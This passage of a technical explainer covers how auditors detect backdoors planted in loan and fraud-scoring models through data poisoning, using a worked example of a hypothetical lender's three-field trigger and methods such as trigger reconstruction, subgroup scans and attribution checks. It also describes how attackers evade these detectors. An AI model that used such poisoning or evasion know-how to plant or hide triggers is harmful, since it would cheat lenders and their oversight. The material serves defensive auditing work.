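$$\sum_x L\big(y_t, f(x')\big) + \lambda\sum_i m_i.$$

$L$ measures how far the output of the model $f$ is from the chosen label $y_t$, so the first sum falls as the model assigns that label to more inputs. The second sum is the size of the mask. Without this penalty, the search could overwrite the whole input with a typical example of the chosen label. Wang and colleagues adjusted $\lambda$ during the search so that the candidate trigger still worked on more than 99% of clean images.

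The auditors repeat the search for every label, which gives one mask size $s_i$ per label, and check whether any is abnormally small. The anomaly index compares each size with the median:

$$A_i = \frac{|s_i - \text{median}(s)|}{1.4826 \times \text{median}_j\,|s_j - \text{median}(s)|}.$$

The constant 1.4826 makes the denominator match the standard deviation when the data follow a normal distribution. Wang and colleagues treat a label as backdoored if its mask is smaller than the median and its index is above 2.

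Suppose the lender also has a model that puts each loan into one of five price bands, and the mask sizes for the bands are 1.9, 5.5, 6.0, 6.6 and 7.0. The median is 6.0. The distances from it are 4.1, 0.5, 0, 0.6 and 1.0, and their median is 0.6. The first band's index is therefore 4.1 / (1.4826 × 0.6), or about 4.6, and the auditors would investigate a possible trigger for that band.

In the original tests, all six backdoored models scored above 3 and the matching clean models scored below 2. The method also flagged 23 labels that were not backdoor targets in a face-recognition model with 1,283 labels. The backdoors were fairly easy to detect because Wang and colleagues had planted those in four of the six models themselves, using poisoning ratios of 10% to 20%, compared with 0.5% at the lender.

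The reconstructed trigger may also differ from the attacker's. In the other two models, which came from an earlier study, the reconstructed masks were between a sixth and an eleventh of the size of the original triggers and were elsewhere in the image, but they still set off the backdoor. A trigger that auditors find this way may therefore not match the exact values that people using the backdoor enter.

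An attacker who knows about the index can try to defeat it. *Pick your Poison* (2023) points out that a trigger can cover a large part of an image and still be hard to see, such as a faint reflection. The trigger's mask is then too large for the index to flag, even if the search reconstructs it correctly.

### Why the index fails with two outcomes

An approve-or-decline model has only two mask sizes, $a$ and $b$. Their median is the midpoint, and both lie $|a-b|/2$ away from it. The median distance is therefore also $|a-b|/2$, and each label's index is

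$$\frac{|a-b|/2}{1.4826 \times |a-b|/2} = \frac{1}{1.4826} \approx 0.674.$$

Trigger sizes of 1.9 and 6.0 give this result, as do sizes of 5.9 and 6.0. The index can't reach 2, however small the trigger is.

This changes how to read *CatBack*'s finding that Neural Cleanse missed every backdoor. Four of *CatBack*'s five datasets have two classes, and 23 of the 24 scores on them were between 0.66 and 0.69, for both clean and backdoored models. Those tests couldn't have detected a backdoor, so they are evidence against the index but not against trigger reconstruction. Only the three tests on the forest data, which has seven classes, could have detected one.

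A third outcome, such as referral to a loan officer, helps only a little, because the index then depends on just two gaps between mask sizes. If the three mask sizes for a model without a backdoor were drawn at random from the same range, the smallest would score above 2 about 25% of the time.

### A detector for two outcomes

Xiang, Miller and Kesidis (2022), in *Post-Training Detection of Backdoor Attacks for Two-Class and Multi-Attack Scenarios*, proposed a test that examines each label separately. At the lender, it would work like this:

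1. Take 20 refused applications.
2. For one of them, find the smallest change that gets it approved.
3. Make the same change to the other 19 and note which of them the model now approves.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 from new random starting points until several searches in a row add no further approvals. Record the share of the 19 that at least one of the changes got approved.
5. Do the same for every other application and average the 20 shares.

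Xiang and colleagues call this average the expected transferability, and a value above one half indicates a backdoor. The threshold comes from a short argument. Pick two refused applications at random, X and Y. Let $p_{\text{both}}$ be the chance that each one's change also works on the other, and $p_{\text{neither}}$ the chance that neither does. In the remaining cases, the change works in only one direction, and by symmetry half of those run from X to Y. The chance that X's change works on Y is therefore

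$$p_{\text{both}} + \tfrac12\,(1 - p_{\text{both}} - p_{\text{neither}}) = \tfrac12 + \tfrac12\,(p_{\text{both}} - p_{\text{neither}}).$$

In a clean image classifier, the smallest change is usually specific to one image, so $p_{\text{neither}}$ is larger than $p_{\text{both}}$ and the result is below one half. In a backdoored model, the trigger works on both inputs, so $p_{\text{both}}$ is larger. Auditors don't need a collection of clean models to set the threshold.

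Xiang and colleagues tested two versions of a backdoor detector on pairs of classes from six image datasets. The version that looks for a faint pattern added across the whole image caught 136 of 145 backdoored models and flagged none of 145 clean ones. The version that looks for a patch replacing part of the image caught 103 of 105 backdoored models but also flagged 14 of the 145 clean ones, about 10%. A trigger that sets fixed values in a few fields is more like a patch, so a lender should probably expect the higher rate of false alarms.

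The expected transferability might be even higher for a loan model, which can be much simpler than an image classifier. A scorecard adds up points for each field, so the easiest way to gain points may be the same for every applicant. For any two refused applicants, the change that gets the lower-scoring one approved would then also work for the other, but not the reverse. This would make the expected transferability about one half, right at the threshold, even without a backdoor. Before relying on the test, auditors could run it on a few models of the same type that they have trained on data they trust.

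### Adapting the search to loan applications

Trigger searches designed for images can return loan applications that nobody could submit. A neural network might receive the loan purpose as 12 columns, with a 1 for the stated purpose and 0 for the rest. An unrestricted search might return 0.6 for home repairs and 0.7 for car purchase. The auditors can allow such values during the search, but they then have to round the result to a single valid purpose and test it again, since rounding can stop a trigger from working.

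Some fields also depend on others. An applicant who earns $3,000 a month and pays $1,200 of it toward debt has a debt ratio of 40%. If the search raises the income to $4,000, the ratio has to fall to 30%. Auditors should therefore let the search change only the raw fields, then run the lender's own data-preparation code to calculate the rest.

Limiting the first search to fields an applicant can control removes many false positives. Applicants choose the amount, term and purpose, and they can misstate their income, but they can't edit the credit bureau's record of past defaults. A second search should cover the other fields, because an employee who enters or corrects applications could change those too.

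A search for fixed values can miss some triggers. The attack in *CatBack* turns each category into a number, adds the same amounts to every poisoned record and limits the results to the range found in the data, so two poisoned records can have different values. To find such a trigger, auditors have to search for the same added amounts across records as well as the same values.

The search results also depend on which applications the search starts from. An applicant just below the threshold may need only a slightly smaller loan to be approved, so the search will return that change instead of a three-field trigger. An applicant far below the threshold would need large ordinary changes, so the trigger is more likely to be the smallest change that works.

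A loan form is also small enough for auditors to try every combination of values in a few fields at a time, so they don't have to know in advance which fields to vary. Suppose the form has 20 fields with about 42 possible values each, and the auditors' computer can score 100,000 applications a second. The auditors try each combination on up to five applications that the model firmly refuses, and drop the combination once two of them are still refused, so most combinations need only two scores.

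| Fields in the trigger | Combinations | Approximate time |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 82 million | 27 minutes |
| 4 | 14.5 billion | 3.4 days |
| 5 | 1.9 trillion | 15 months |

A trigger with a 95% attack success rate would pass this screen about 98% of the time. The auditors can then test the combinations that pass on more applications. An attacker who expects such a search could use a trigger with five or more fields, but people using the backdoor would then have to match more details on their applications.

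### Planted triggers and dominant features

Some of the surviving combinations will not be backdoor triggers, because a good loan model should respond strongly to some fields. Image models have the same problem. In *Pick your Poison*, the trigger that Neural Cleanse reconstructed for the "airplane" label looked like an airplane.

*Backdoor Attacks on Transformers for Tabular Data* tried a simple version of the search on tables, setting one field at a time to each possible value, including some just outside the normal range, and recording how the model classified the test set. In the forest data, elevation matters so much that high values pushed even a clean model towards one class. Setting elevation near one particular value also made the backdoored model put every test record into a class the attacker had not targeted. When the attacker used slope, a less important field, these misleading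 results disappeared and the search could find the trigger.

Triggers that used two fields were harder to find because changing only one field didn't fully activate the backdoor. In the loan data, setting the sub-grade, a finer version of the credit grade, to one particular value made a clean model give the same answer more than 90% of the time. A search for the smallest change would probably have returned that value instead of the real trigger. The study concluded that this kind of defence is hard to adapt to tables.

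Auditors can separate many of these cases by testing the fields individually and together. Suppose they edit 1,000 refused applications at the lender and get these results:

| Change | Approved afterwards |
|---|---|
| Term set to 42 months | 12 |
| Purpose set to home repairs | 9 |
| Income changed to end in 37 | 1 |
| All three | 950 |
| Debts halved | 280 |
| Debts set to zero | 610 |

Clearing an applicant's debts has a large effect on approval, and halving them has part of that effect. Both results make financial sense. The three trigger values do almost nothing separately, but together they get 95% of the applications approved. The auditors should also test terms of 41 and 43 months, because it would be hard to find a legitimate reason for approval to depend on a term of exactly 42.

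This comparison won't settle every case, because an attacker can use a single important field as the trigger, and untampered data can produce narrow combinations, such as the farm workers whose loan terms match the harvest. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall et al., 2026) uses the term "natural Trojans" for weaknesses that a model develops when it learns a misleading shortcut from its data, and warns that attackers may be able to exploit them just like planted triggers. The lender therefore has to fix such a weakness whether or not someone planted it.

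Repayment records can also help. If past borrowers with the suspicious combination repaid unusually often, the model may have learned a real pattern. The auditors should take those outcomes from the bank's payment records rather than from the training table.

### Reading tree models

The gradient methods above don't work directly on tree models, whose scores jump at each split and stay flat in between. Auditors can still try every combination and read the rules in the trees.

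A model such as XGBoost adds up the outputs of many small trees. In each tree, an application follows yes-or-no splits to an endpoint called a leaf, which adds a fixed amount to the log-odds of repayment. Auditors can run trusted applications through the model and look for leaves that few of them reach but that strongly push the score towards approval.

Suppose 12 of the lender's trees have a leaf for home-repair loans with terms between 41.5 and 42.5 months, and each of these leaves adds 0.4 to the log-odds of repayment. Together they add 4.8, which multiplies the odds by about 120 and would raise an applicant's predicted chance of repaying from 20% to 97%. None of the 12 leaves looks extreme on its own, so the auditors have to add up the contributions across trees.

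These leaves may well ignore the income ending. The attacker planted 1,000 of the roughly 1,160 home-repair loans with 42-month terms in the poisoned table, so loan purpose and term are enough to predict the false label. To isolate the income ending as well, the trees would need pairs of splits a dollar apart, such as $3,436.50 and $3,437.50. Auditors can search for such pairs, which clean data should rarely produce.

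Auditors should count the trusted applications that reach each leaf instead of the training records. The 1,000 poisoned records make the leaves seem well supported, but only about eight in 10,000 honest applications would reach them. Small leaves can also have extreme values by chance, because a small group of honest loans may contain no defaults.

A monotonicity test checks that the score moves in the right direction when one field changes. With everything else equal, a higher income shouldn't turn an approval into a refusal. If the model approves an applicant who earns $3,437 but refuses the same applicant at $3,438, the auditors need to find out why. They would see this only if the application already had the other two trigger values and they raised the income a dollar at a time. Steps of $100 starting from $3,000 would never reach an income ending in 37.

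Some training software can prevent the score from falling as income rises. This would stop an attacker from using the income ending as a trigger, because approval at $3,437 would guarantee approval at every higher income. An attacker could still use the loan purpose, which has no natural order. A brief search found no published measurements of how often monotonicity tests or leaf inspection catch backdoors, so auditors should treat both as quick extra checks.

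### Comparing successive versions

If the lender still has an earlier version of the model, the auditors can search for a change to refused applications that gets them approved by the new version but not by the old one. A backdoor planted in the latest retraining will be only in the new version. Comparing the two also removes many innocent results, because a field that legitimately dominates the decision will usually dominate it in both versions.

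The auditors should add each candidate trigger to the same refused applications, run them through both versions of the model, and compare the approval rates. If the old version approves 2% of the applications with the 42-month combination and the new version approves 95%, the auditors know which retraining to investigate. Counting the ordinary decisions that differ between the two versions is much less useful, because legitimate retraining also changes some decisions.

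The comparison fails if both versions have the backdoor, and it can miss one that an attacker builds up gradually. The auditors should also compare the current model with the oldest version that still accepts the same input fields. The old version could have a backdoor too, but an attacker who joined the firm last year probably didn't tamper with a file from three years ago if its hash still matches the one recorded then.

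Firms often compress a neural network before using it by rounding its parameters to fewer digits. This process, called quantization, also creates a new version of the model. *Quantization Backdoors to Deep Learning Commercial Frameworks* (2021) studied backdoors that become active only after quantization. When the detection tool Neural Cleanse gave stable results, it passed the full-precision models as clean. It flagged the compressed versions in four combinations of network and image dataset. An auditor who tested only the developer's original file could therefore have approved a model whose compressed version had a working backdoor.

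### Detectors trained on other models

Auditors can also train a classifier to recognise backdoored models, as in Meta Neural Trojan Detection (MNTD). They train many models, plant backdoors in about half, and use them all as training examples for the classifier. Each example consists of one model's parameters, or its outputs on a fixed set of inputs, and the label "clean" or "backdoored".

Xiang and colleagues object that this requires either clean models for the same task or enough labelled data and computing power to train them. Computing power is a minor problem for a small loan model. If one takes 25 seconds to train, the auditors can train 200 in about 83 minutes. Getting the data is harder because the auditors need a table they trust. If they train the supposedly clean models on the 1,000 poisoned records, the detector will learn to classify the attacker's backdoor as normal. The auditors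 also have to choose which triggers to plant, so the detector may miss kinds they didn't think of.

### The TrojAI tests

TrojAI, a research programme run by the US intelligence agency IARPA, provides the largest set of measurements. Reese and colleagues published its final report in January 2026. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and other evaluators built 19,264 models in 27 sets and planted backdoors in roughly half of them. Research teams used some of the models to develop detectors, then sent their software to NIST. NIST ran it without a network connection on models withheld from the teams, so that nobody could inspect those models by hand.

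*Cassandra* (2020) reports that its detector found 96% of the backdoored models in an early test set, and that 99% of the models it flagged had a backdoor. Later test rounds covered harder tasks, including language models. The cyber-security rounds, some of which used small neural networks with only a few layers, are the closest to a lender's problem.

The programme measured detectors mainly by AUC, the chance that a detector scores a random backdoored model higher than a random clean one. Guessing gives 0.5. AUC doesn't directly show how many backdoors auditors would miss, so the last column below converts it to a miss rate. The conversion assumes that the scores of clean and backdoored models follow normal distributions with the same spread, and that auditors accept false alarms on 5% of clean models.

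| Models under test | Method | AUC | Estimated share of backdoors found |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDF malware detectors | Classifier trained on field contributions | up to 0.99 | 95% |
| Android app classifiers | Trigger reconstruction | 0.99 | 95% |
| Image classifiers, February 2021 | Trigger reconstruction | 0.93 | 67% |
| Detectors of hackers' control traffic, February 2024 | Trigger reconstruction | 0.71 | 19% |

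The PDF result is encouraging for lenders because its method can work on tables. The method measures how much each part of the input contributes to the model's output, then trains a classifier to tell clean models from backdoored ones by those contributions. The network-traffic result suggests that detection may not work as well everywhere. Its AUC has a standard error of about 0.07 because the test set had only 48 models, but even an AUC of 0.85 would mean missing more than half the backdoors at this rate of false alarms.

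Reese and colleagues consider trigger reconstruction arguably the most successful approach, with acceptable results in more than half of the rounds. They found that it works less well when several triggers lead to the same output or when a trigger resembles ordinary data. Methods that search the parameters for statistical anomalies were much faster and worked best on small models, provided the team had similar clean and backdoored models for comparison.

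Detectors often did worse on models unlike those their teams had prepared for. The evaluators ran detectors from each of three image-classification rounds on the models from the other two. One team's detectors from the second round, in December 2020, did well on that round's models but poorly on those from the first and third. Another team's second-round detectors still worked on the first-round models, but none worked well on the third-round models. By the third round, this team had detectors that did well on the first-round models and reasonably well on the second-round models, so experience with more kinds of models seems to help.

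All three rounds involved images, and moving a detector to a different kind of data took the teams significant extra work. None of the 27 sets contained credit or payment-fraud models. A lender can't assume that any of these detection rates apply to its own model, but it can measure how well a detector works on that model. The auditors could plant triggers in copies of the loan model, keep some kinds of trigger out of the detector's development, and count how many of the withheld kinds the detector finds.

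## Reviewing the decisions a model has made

A bank that can't examine a model's training data or parameters still has a record of the model's decisions. If someone has used a backdoor, that record contains the trigger. At the hypothetical lender, the auditors have to find the 20 triggered applications among the month's 10,000 without knowing what they have in common.

### What the decision log should contain

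The log should let auditors replay a decision, which means running the same application through the same model again and comparing the results.

| Item in each entry | Why auditors need it |
|---|---|
| Raw inputs, as the applicant or clerk entered them | A log that stored only income rounded to the nearest hundred would lose the ending in 37 |
| Transformed inputs | These are the values the model received, including ratios and category codes |
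| Hashes of the model file and preparation code | They identify which archived files to use |
| Score | A very high score for an applicant with weak finances is suspicious in itself |
| Threshold and any later rules | They turn the score into a decision, and someone could tamper with them |
| Explanation | It shows which fields contributed most to the score |
| Human override, with the person and reason | It separates the model's decisions from the staff's |
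| Time, branch and broker | Suspicious approvals may come from one source |
| Later outcome and its date | It shows whether the approval was a mistake |

US lenders have to tell refused applicants why they were refused, so a lender may store explanations only for refusals. A backdoor in a loan model usually produces approvals, so the lender needs to log explanations for approvals too.

The lender should keep the log where the engineers can't edit it, and compare it with the payments made to borrowers. If an attacker deleted the entries for 13 approvals, the lender would find 13 loans with no logged decision.

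### Replaying past decisions

The auditors load the archived model and preparation code that match the logged hashes, run the raw inputs through them and compare each stage with the log. If the transformed inputs differ, the lender was running different preparation code. If the transformed inputs match but the score differs, the lender was running a different model. If the score matches but the decision differs, the cause is in the threshold, the later rules or an override. Processors round differently, so the auditors should ignore differences in the last few decimal places.

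Auditors can catch a swapped model file by replaying a small random sample of decisions. If a different file ran for one day of a 30-day month, nearly every score from that day would probably be slightly off, and 89 random replays would have a 95% chance of including at least one of those scores. An attacker might instead add a rule after the model that approves anyone with the trigger. That rule would change only 14 decisions, because the model would have approved six of the 20 applicants with the trigger anyway. Auditors would then need 2,139 replays for the same 95% chance. A computer that scores 100,000 applications a second can replay all 10,000 of the month's applications in a tenth of a second, so sampling makes sense only if a vendor charges for queries.

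If the lender has lost the archived file, a retrained neural network may not be a good substitute. Kühlem and colleagues found that their network's performance varied from one training run to the next.

Replay can't expose a backdoor that the model learned in training. The archived file has the same backdoor, so all 20 applications will get the same answers as before.

### Comparing with a challenger model

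To find a learned backdoor, auditors can compare the model with a challenger, a separately built model that scores the same applications. The Federal Reserve's SR 26-2 mentions benchmarking against other models and comparing outputs with real outcomes as ways to validate a model. In a backdoor audit, the main benefit of using a challenger is that reviewers have far fewer decisions to read.

Suppose the reviewers have no challenger and draw decisions at random. If all 20 triggered applications are bad approvals, they make up 0.2% of the month's decisions. By the formula for sampling training records, the reviewers need to check 1,497 decisions for a 95% chance of finding at least one. If they have a challenger that disagrees with the model on 3% of the 9,980 honest applications and on all 20 triggered ones, there are about 319 disagreements, of which 6.3% are triggered. The reviewers then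 need to check 47 of those disagreements for the same 95% chance.

These figures are slightly too favourable. The model refused one of the 20 applicants, and six of the other 19 deserved approval, so a good challenger would disagree with the model on only 13. But the reviewers can ignore applications that only the challenger would approve, because a loan trigger makes the model approve applications it should refuse. The last row below assumes that half of the disagreements unrelated to the trigger are applications that only the challenger would approve.

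| Reviewers draw from | Decisions | Bad approvals among them | Reviews for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| All decisions | 10,000 | 20 | 1,497 |
| All disagreements | 319 | 20 | 47 |
| All decisions | 10,000 | 13 | 2,303 |
| All disagreements | 312 | 13 | 71 |
| Approvals that the challenger would refuse | 163 | 13 | 36 |

Reviewers can do better still by starting with the largest differences in score. Most disagreements not caused by a backdoor are about borderline applicants, to whom the two models might give a 79% and an 81% chance of repaying. When an applicant's data contains the backdoor's trigger, the audited model might give a 97% chance and the challenger 20%.

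The calculation also assumes that reviewers recognise bad approvals. If they miss half of them, the number of reviews needed rises from 47 to 95. A bad approval shouldn't be too hard to recognise when the applicant has heavy debts and a low income, but a reviewer who sees the model's score of 97% may assume that the score reflects information they don't have.

A more serious problem arises if the lender trained the challenger on the same 1,000 poisoned records. The challenger may then learn the same backdoor and agree with the model on every triggered application, so reviewing the disagreements would find none of them. Choosing a different type of model doesn't solve this, since the same poisoned tables have put backdoors in both neural networks and tree models.

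The lender could instead train the challenger only on loans whose contracts and bank payments it has checked, or on a table it archived before the suspected attacker arrived. A challenger trained on less data will be less accurate and disagree more often. But even if it disagreed on 10% of honest applications, the auditors would need only 151 reviews to find one of the 20, about a tenth as many as with random sampling.

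Disagreement between models can also help find poisoned samples in the training data. *Trigger Value Selection in Clean-Label Malware Backdoors* (2026) lists it among the signals that existing defences use, along with unusual values and clusters.

### Searching for unusual groups

Someone reading applications one at a time may not notice what the bad approvals share. Auditors can use a subgroup scan to look for groups of applicants whom the model approves more often than expected:

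1. List every combination of values in three fields that at least ten applications share.
2. Use the challenger to estimate how many applicants in each group should get approval.
3. Calculate the probability of at least as many approvals as the group actually received.
4. Adjust for the number of groups tested.

At the lender, the triggered group has 20 applicants. The challenger would approve about 30% of them, or six, but the model approved 19. If each applicant independently had a 30% chance, the probability of 19 or more approvals would be

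$$\sum_{k=19}^{20}\binom{20}{k}\,0.3^k\,0.7^{20-k},$$

or about 1.7 in a billion.

The adjustment matters because the scan tests many groups. With 20 fields, each application belongs to 1,140 groups, one for each choice of three fields. The 10,000 applications could form up to 1.14 million groups of ten or more. At the usual 5% significance level, chance alone could flag about 57,000 of them. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, which lowers the threshold to 44 in a billion. The triggered group's p-value is still well below that threshold.

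If the auditors had counted all 82 million combinations as tests, the threshold would have been 0.6 in a billion, and the triggered group would have narrowly missed it. Setting a minimum group size therefore helps, but the auditors have to choose it before they look at the approvals. Otherwise they could pick whichever size made a particular group significant, and the correction would no longer be valid.

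Bonferroni is also stricter than necessary, because the groups overlap heavily. The auditors can instead simulate the month by generating 10,000 random decisions from the challenger's probabilities. They run the whole scan on these decisions and record the smallest probability it finds. They repeat this 1,000 times and set the threshold at the value that only 5% of the recorded probabilities fall below. If the reviewers have time to check many groups, the auditors could use the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged groups rather than the chance of any false alarm.

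Neither correction accounts for errors in the challenger. If the challenger was trained on data from few seasonal farm workers and underestimates their chance of repaying, the scan will flag them, however strict the threshold is.

Auditors can run the same scan on losses, but the results take longer to reach significance. Suppose 10% of the lender's approved loans normally default, but 60% of the 13 bad approvals do. About eight of the 19 triggered loans would then default, compared with an expected two. The probability of that happening by chance is about 0.03%, which is far too high to be significant after the correction. With three months of loans, about 25 of 57 would default. The probability of that is about 4 in 100 billion, which is low enough to be significant even though the scan now covers three times as many applications.

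### Looking for repeated values

The lender can simply count repeated values, without a challenger model or outcome data. All three trigger values should appear together by chance about once a year, but the lender sees them together 20 times in one month.

The individual values of a trigger can look ordinary. In one attack, *Backdoor Attacks on Transformers for Tabular Data* set three important fields to their most common values, after checking that no clean record had all three. A lender that compared each field separately with previous months would notice very little, but a combination that had never occurred before would now appear repeatedly.

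Honest applicants can also produce repeated combinations. If a roofing company advertises a 42-month loan, the lender will suddenly receive many similar applications for home repairs. But the applicants' incomes shouldn't all end in the same two digits.

The count is much less useful against an attack like *CatBack*'s, whose trigger is a set of amounts added to the original values rather than a set of fixed values. Auditors could instead compare the applications with supporting documents and look for repeated differences, such as 20 applicants who each state an income exactly $400 above the one on their payslips.

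### Changing one field at a time

The auditors now have a list of suspicious approvals. To see what each one depends on, they can change one field, run the application again and note the new score. With 20 fields and about 42 possible values in each, there are 820 such changes per application. The lender's computer could test every application from the month in 82 seconds.

It is easier to break a trigger this way than to discover one. Adding one trigger value to a refused application does almost nothing, but if an approved application already has all three, changing any one of them switches the backdoor off. Here are the model's estimates of the chance of repayment for three invented applicants, with approval at 80%:

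| Change | Applicant with the trigger | Borderline applicant | Strong applicant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | 81% | 97% |
| Income lowered by $1 | 20% | 81% | 97% |
| Term shortened by one month | 20% | 81% | 97% |
| Debts raised by 10% | 97% | 78% | 96% |

The borderline applicant loses approval when their debts rise, which is sensible because higher debts make a loan harder to repay. The applicant with the trigger keeps approval when their debts rise but loses it when their income changes by a dollar. If the model had learned to rely only on the purpose and term, as a tree model might, changing the income by a dollar would have no effect, but changing the term would still change the decision.

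A reversed decision doesn't prove that a model has a backdoor. *Boundary on the Table* (2025) reports that searches for small changes that would fool ordinary tabular models, including models for credit-card approval, often succeeded more than 95% of the time. Auditors should therefore check how far the score falls, whether the change has any financial meaning, and whether it has the same effect on other suspicious approvals.

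### Perturbation tests on live applications

Input-perturbation tests change many parts of an input at once. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2019) designed the best-known of these tests, STRIP, to catch images containing a trigger while a model is in use. STRIP blends the incoming image with various other images and records the model's answer for each blend. The answers should vary with the added image if the incoming image is clean, but if it contains a trigger, the model keeps giving the answer the attacker chose.

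STRIP measures this variation as entropy. For a loan model, let $q$ be the share of altered copies that the model approves. The entropy is

$$H=-q\log_2 q-(1-q)\log_2(1-q).$$

If the model approves 60 of 100 copies, the entropy is 0.97, close to the maximum of 1. If it approves 95, the entropy is 0.29. With a threshold of 0.4, for example, STRIP would treat the application as suspicious.

A version for loans would have to replace whole fields with those of other applicants instead of blending them. *Expose Backdoors on the Way* (2022) describes a similar version for text that replaces some of the words, 5% in most of the paper's experiments. On a form with 20 fields, 5% is one field.

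It is difficult to choose how many fields to replace. If the auditors replace one at random, the lender's three-field trigger survives in 85% of the copies, compared with 40% if they replace five and only 11% if they replace ten. Replacing many fields therefore destroys the stability that STRIP is meant to detect. But if the auditors replace only one or two, an honest applicant with good finances will also be approved nearly every time. The problem is worse when the model has only two outcomes, because many honest applicants are far from the threshold.

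*Jigsaw Puzzle* (2022) measured STRIP's performance on a comparable problem, a two-outcome malware classifier whose inputs are lists of features. It mixed each input with 100 clean ones. Against an ordinary backdoor, STRIP had an AUC of 0.80, where 0.5 is guessing. Applied to the lender's month, its error rates would give these results:

| False alarms allowed | Honest applications flagged | Triggered applications found |
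|---|---|---|
| 15% | about 1,500 | 13 of 20 |
| 3% | about 300 | fewer than 1 of 20 |

In the earlier example, the challenger's decisions also differed from the audited model's on about 300 honest applications, but its list included all 20 triggered ones. That perfect detection rate was assumed, not measured, so the comparison somewhat favors the challenger. Still, a lender that can check only 300 applications has little reason to choose STRIP.

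The test did even worse against a selective backdoor, which works only for a chosen family of malware. The AUC fell below 0.5, and STRIP missed at least 88% of the triggered inputs even at a 15% false-alarm rate. A loan backdoor could similarly work only for certain applicants, such as the self-employed. *Low-ASR Backdoors* (2026) found a similar weakness with triggers that work only part of the time, because the entropy of triggered inputs overlaps with that of clean ones.

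A reversed version of the test may suit loan models better. The auditors copy a few fields from an approved application into applications that the model firmly refuses, and check whether the model now approves them. They try every group of three fields and drop a group once two of the altered applications are still refused. An approved application contains 1,140 such groups, so testing 10,000 applications would take about four minutes, assuming two scores per group.

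This method also makes it practical to search for larger triggers. The people using the backdoor have already entered the right values, so the search can be limited to five-field combinations that appear in the month's applications. This would take about 52 minutes instead of 15 months. Some results will be false alarms, because copying a wealthy applicant's income and debts into a refused application can legitimately get it approved. A brief literature search found no published test of this approach on loan data.

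### What explanations can reveal

Feature-attribution methods divide a model's score among the input fields. SHAP, one of the most widely used, gives each field a value for its contribution to a single prediction, as *Explanation-Guided Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers* (2020) describes. It is based on the Shapley value from game theory:

$$\phi_j=\sum_{S\subseteq F\setminus\{j\}}\frac{|S|!\,(p-|S|-1)!}{p!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{j\})-v(S)\big].$$

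$F$ is the set of all $p$ fields, and $v(S)$ is the model's expected score given only the fields in $S$. The formula averages the change in expected score when field $j$ is added, over every possible order of adding the fields one by one.

Suppose the lender's trigger again adds 4.8 to the log-odds of repayment, but only when all three values are present. Whatever order the fields are added in, the score jumps when the last of the three appears. Each trigger field comes last in a third of the orders, so each contributes about 1.6 on average. If the loan term normally contributes about 0.1, an auditor who examined this one approval would want to know why the term contributed 16 times as much.

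The signal nearly disappears in a summary of the whole month. SHAP importance is usually averaged across the dataset, as *Evaluating Standard Feature Sets Towards Increased Generalisability and Explainability* (2021) describes in a study of network attacks. If the loan term has an average contribution of 0.100 in honest applications, the 20 triggered ones raise the overall average to 0.103. *Backdoor Attacks on Transformers for Tabular Data* found that its rankings of important features stayed mostly the same after the attack. Auditors should therefore list, for each field, the individual applications in which it contributed most, instead of comparing averages.

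Checking which fields a decision depended on works best for fields that normally matter little. In Kühlem and colleagues' health-insurance model, before any attack, smoking and age affected the predictions most, and city had little effect. One of the patterns they later planted included the city of York. If a low predicted claim depended mainly on living in York, an auditor would have good reason to investigate.

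Kumar and Kasyap (2026), in *Crushing the Evidence*, measured how strongly explanations point to planted triggers in small neural networks. They used Integrated Gradients, which adds up the model's sensitivity to each field along a path from a reference input to the real one. With ordinary backdoors, the trigger fields scored 0.40 on a German credit dataset and 1.25 on an online payments dataset. They argue that such scores make these backdoors easy to expose, but they give no scores for the same fields in clean models, so it isn't clear how unusual the backdoor scores are. On the credit data, the backdoor also cut accuracy on clean data from 72% to 63%, a drop that an ordinary test would probably have caught.

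Kumar and Kasyap also showed that an attacker who controls training can reduce the trigger's scores to almost zero while the attack still succeeds at least 90% of the time. A reassuring explanation is therefore weak evidence when auditors suspect whoever trained the model.

People also have to interpret the explanations. A user study in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020) showed people explanations from an image model that relied on misleading backgrounds. Most said that the explanation didn't highlight the part they expected, yet they didn't convincingly reject the model. A loan officer might react the same way to an approval that depends on a 42-month term, especially without a list of 18 similar approvals.

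*Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022) examined a problem closer to an auditor's, in which the person doesn't know in advance what misleading signal to look for. In the earlier research it summarises, one study found that certain explanations could detect a model's reliance on a misleading signal, while another found that they didn't work for signals people can't see in the image. The income ending is more like an invisible signal, because a SHAP chart would probably show only that "income" contributed a lot, which is normal for a loan decision.

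The lender can test its explanations of the model's decisions before relying on them. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) plants triggers in image models so that researchers know which parts of the input an explanation should highlight. Auditors could plant triggers in copies of the loan model, mix triggered approvals with ordinary ones, and see how many of the triggered approvals the reviewers find.

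### Late and missing evidence

An unused trigger leaves nothing in the log, and a trigger used only once is still hard to find. Suppose an attacker sends one triggered transfer past a lender's fraud model in a month with 50,000 transfers. Auditors reviewing transfers at random would have to check 47,500 of them for a 95% chance of finding it. If a challenger model disagreed with the fraud model on 3% of the transfers, and the triggered one was among them, the auditors would need to check only about 1,425 for the same chance.

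Outcomes may arrive too late to prevent most of the damage. If a default takes six months to appear on average, the scan for losses would get the three months of results it needs about nine months after the first triggered loan, when the lender would already have made about 117 bad loans. Missed first payments would provide an earlier warning, because someone who never intended to repay may make no payments at all. But an attacker who knows this can make the first few payments.

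Refused applicants have no repayment outcome. This matters most if the backdoor causes refusals, for instance to drive a group of customers to a competitor. It also affects the challenger, which is trained only on people the lender approved and may predict poorly for the kind of applicant the lender usually refuses. The lender could approve a small random share of refused applicants to see whether they repay. If it did this for 40 people a month and 16 defaulted without repaying anything, it would lose $240,000 on loans averaging $15,000, more than the $195,000 that the backdoor could cost. A cheaper option is to check credit-bureau records for refused applicants who borrowed elsewhere, though another lender may have offered them different terms.

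The missing outcomes can strengthen a backdoor in a fraud model. Investigators usually check only the transactions the model flags, so a fraud it misses may stay in the records as an honest transaction. If the lender retrains on those records, each successful use of the trigger adds another poisoned record without further work by the attacker. Customers will report some stolen payments, but nobody is likely to report a transfer that launders money.

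Investigating only the claims a model flags misses any fraud among the claims it passes. Kühlem and colleagues' tree model flagged 727 of 1,542 vehicle-insurance test claims and passed the other 815, four of which were fraudulent. The researchers knew about those four only because the dataset had a label for every claim. To learn whether fraud is getting through, an insurer would have to investigate a random sample of the claims its model passes.

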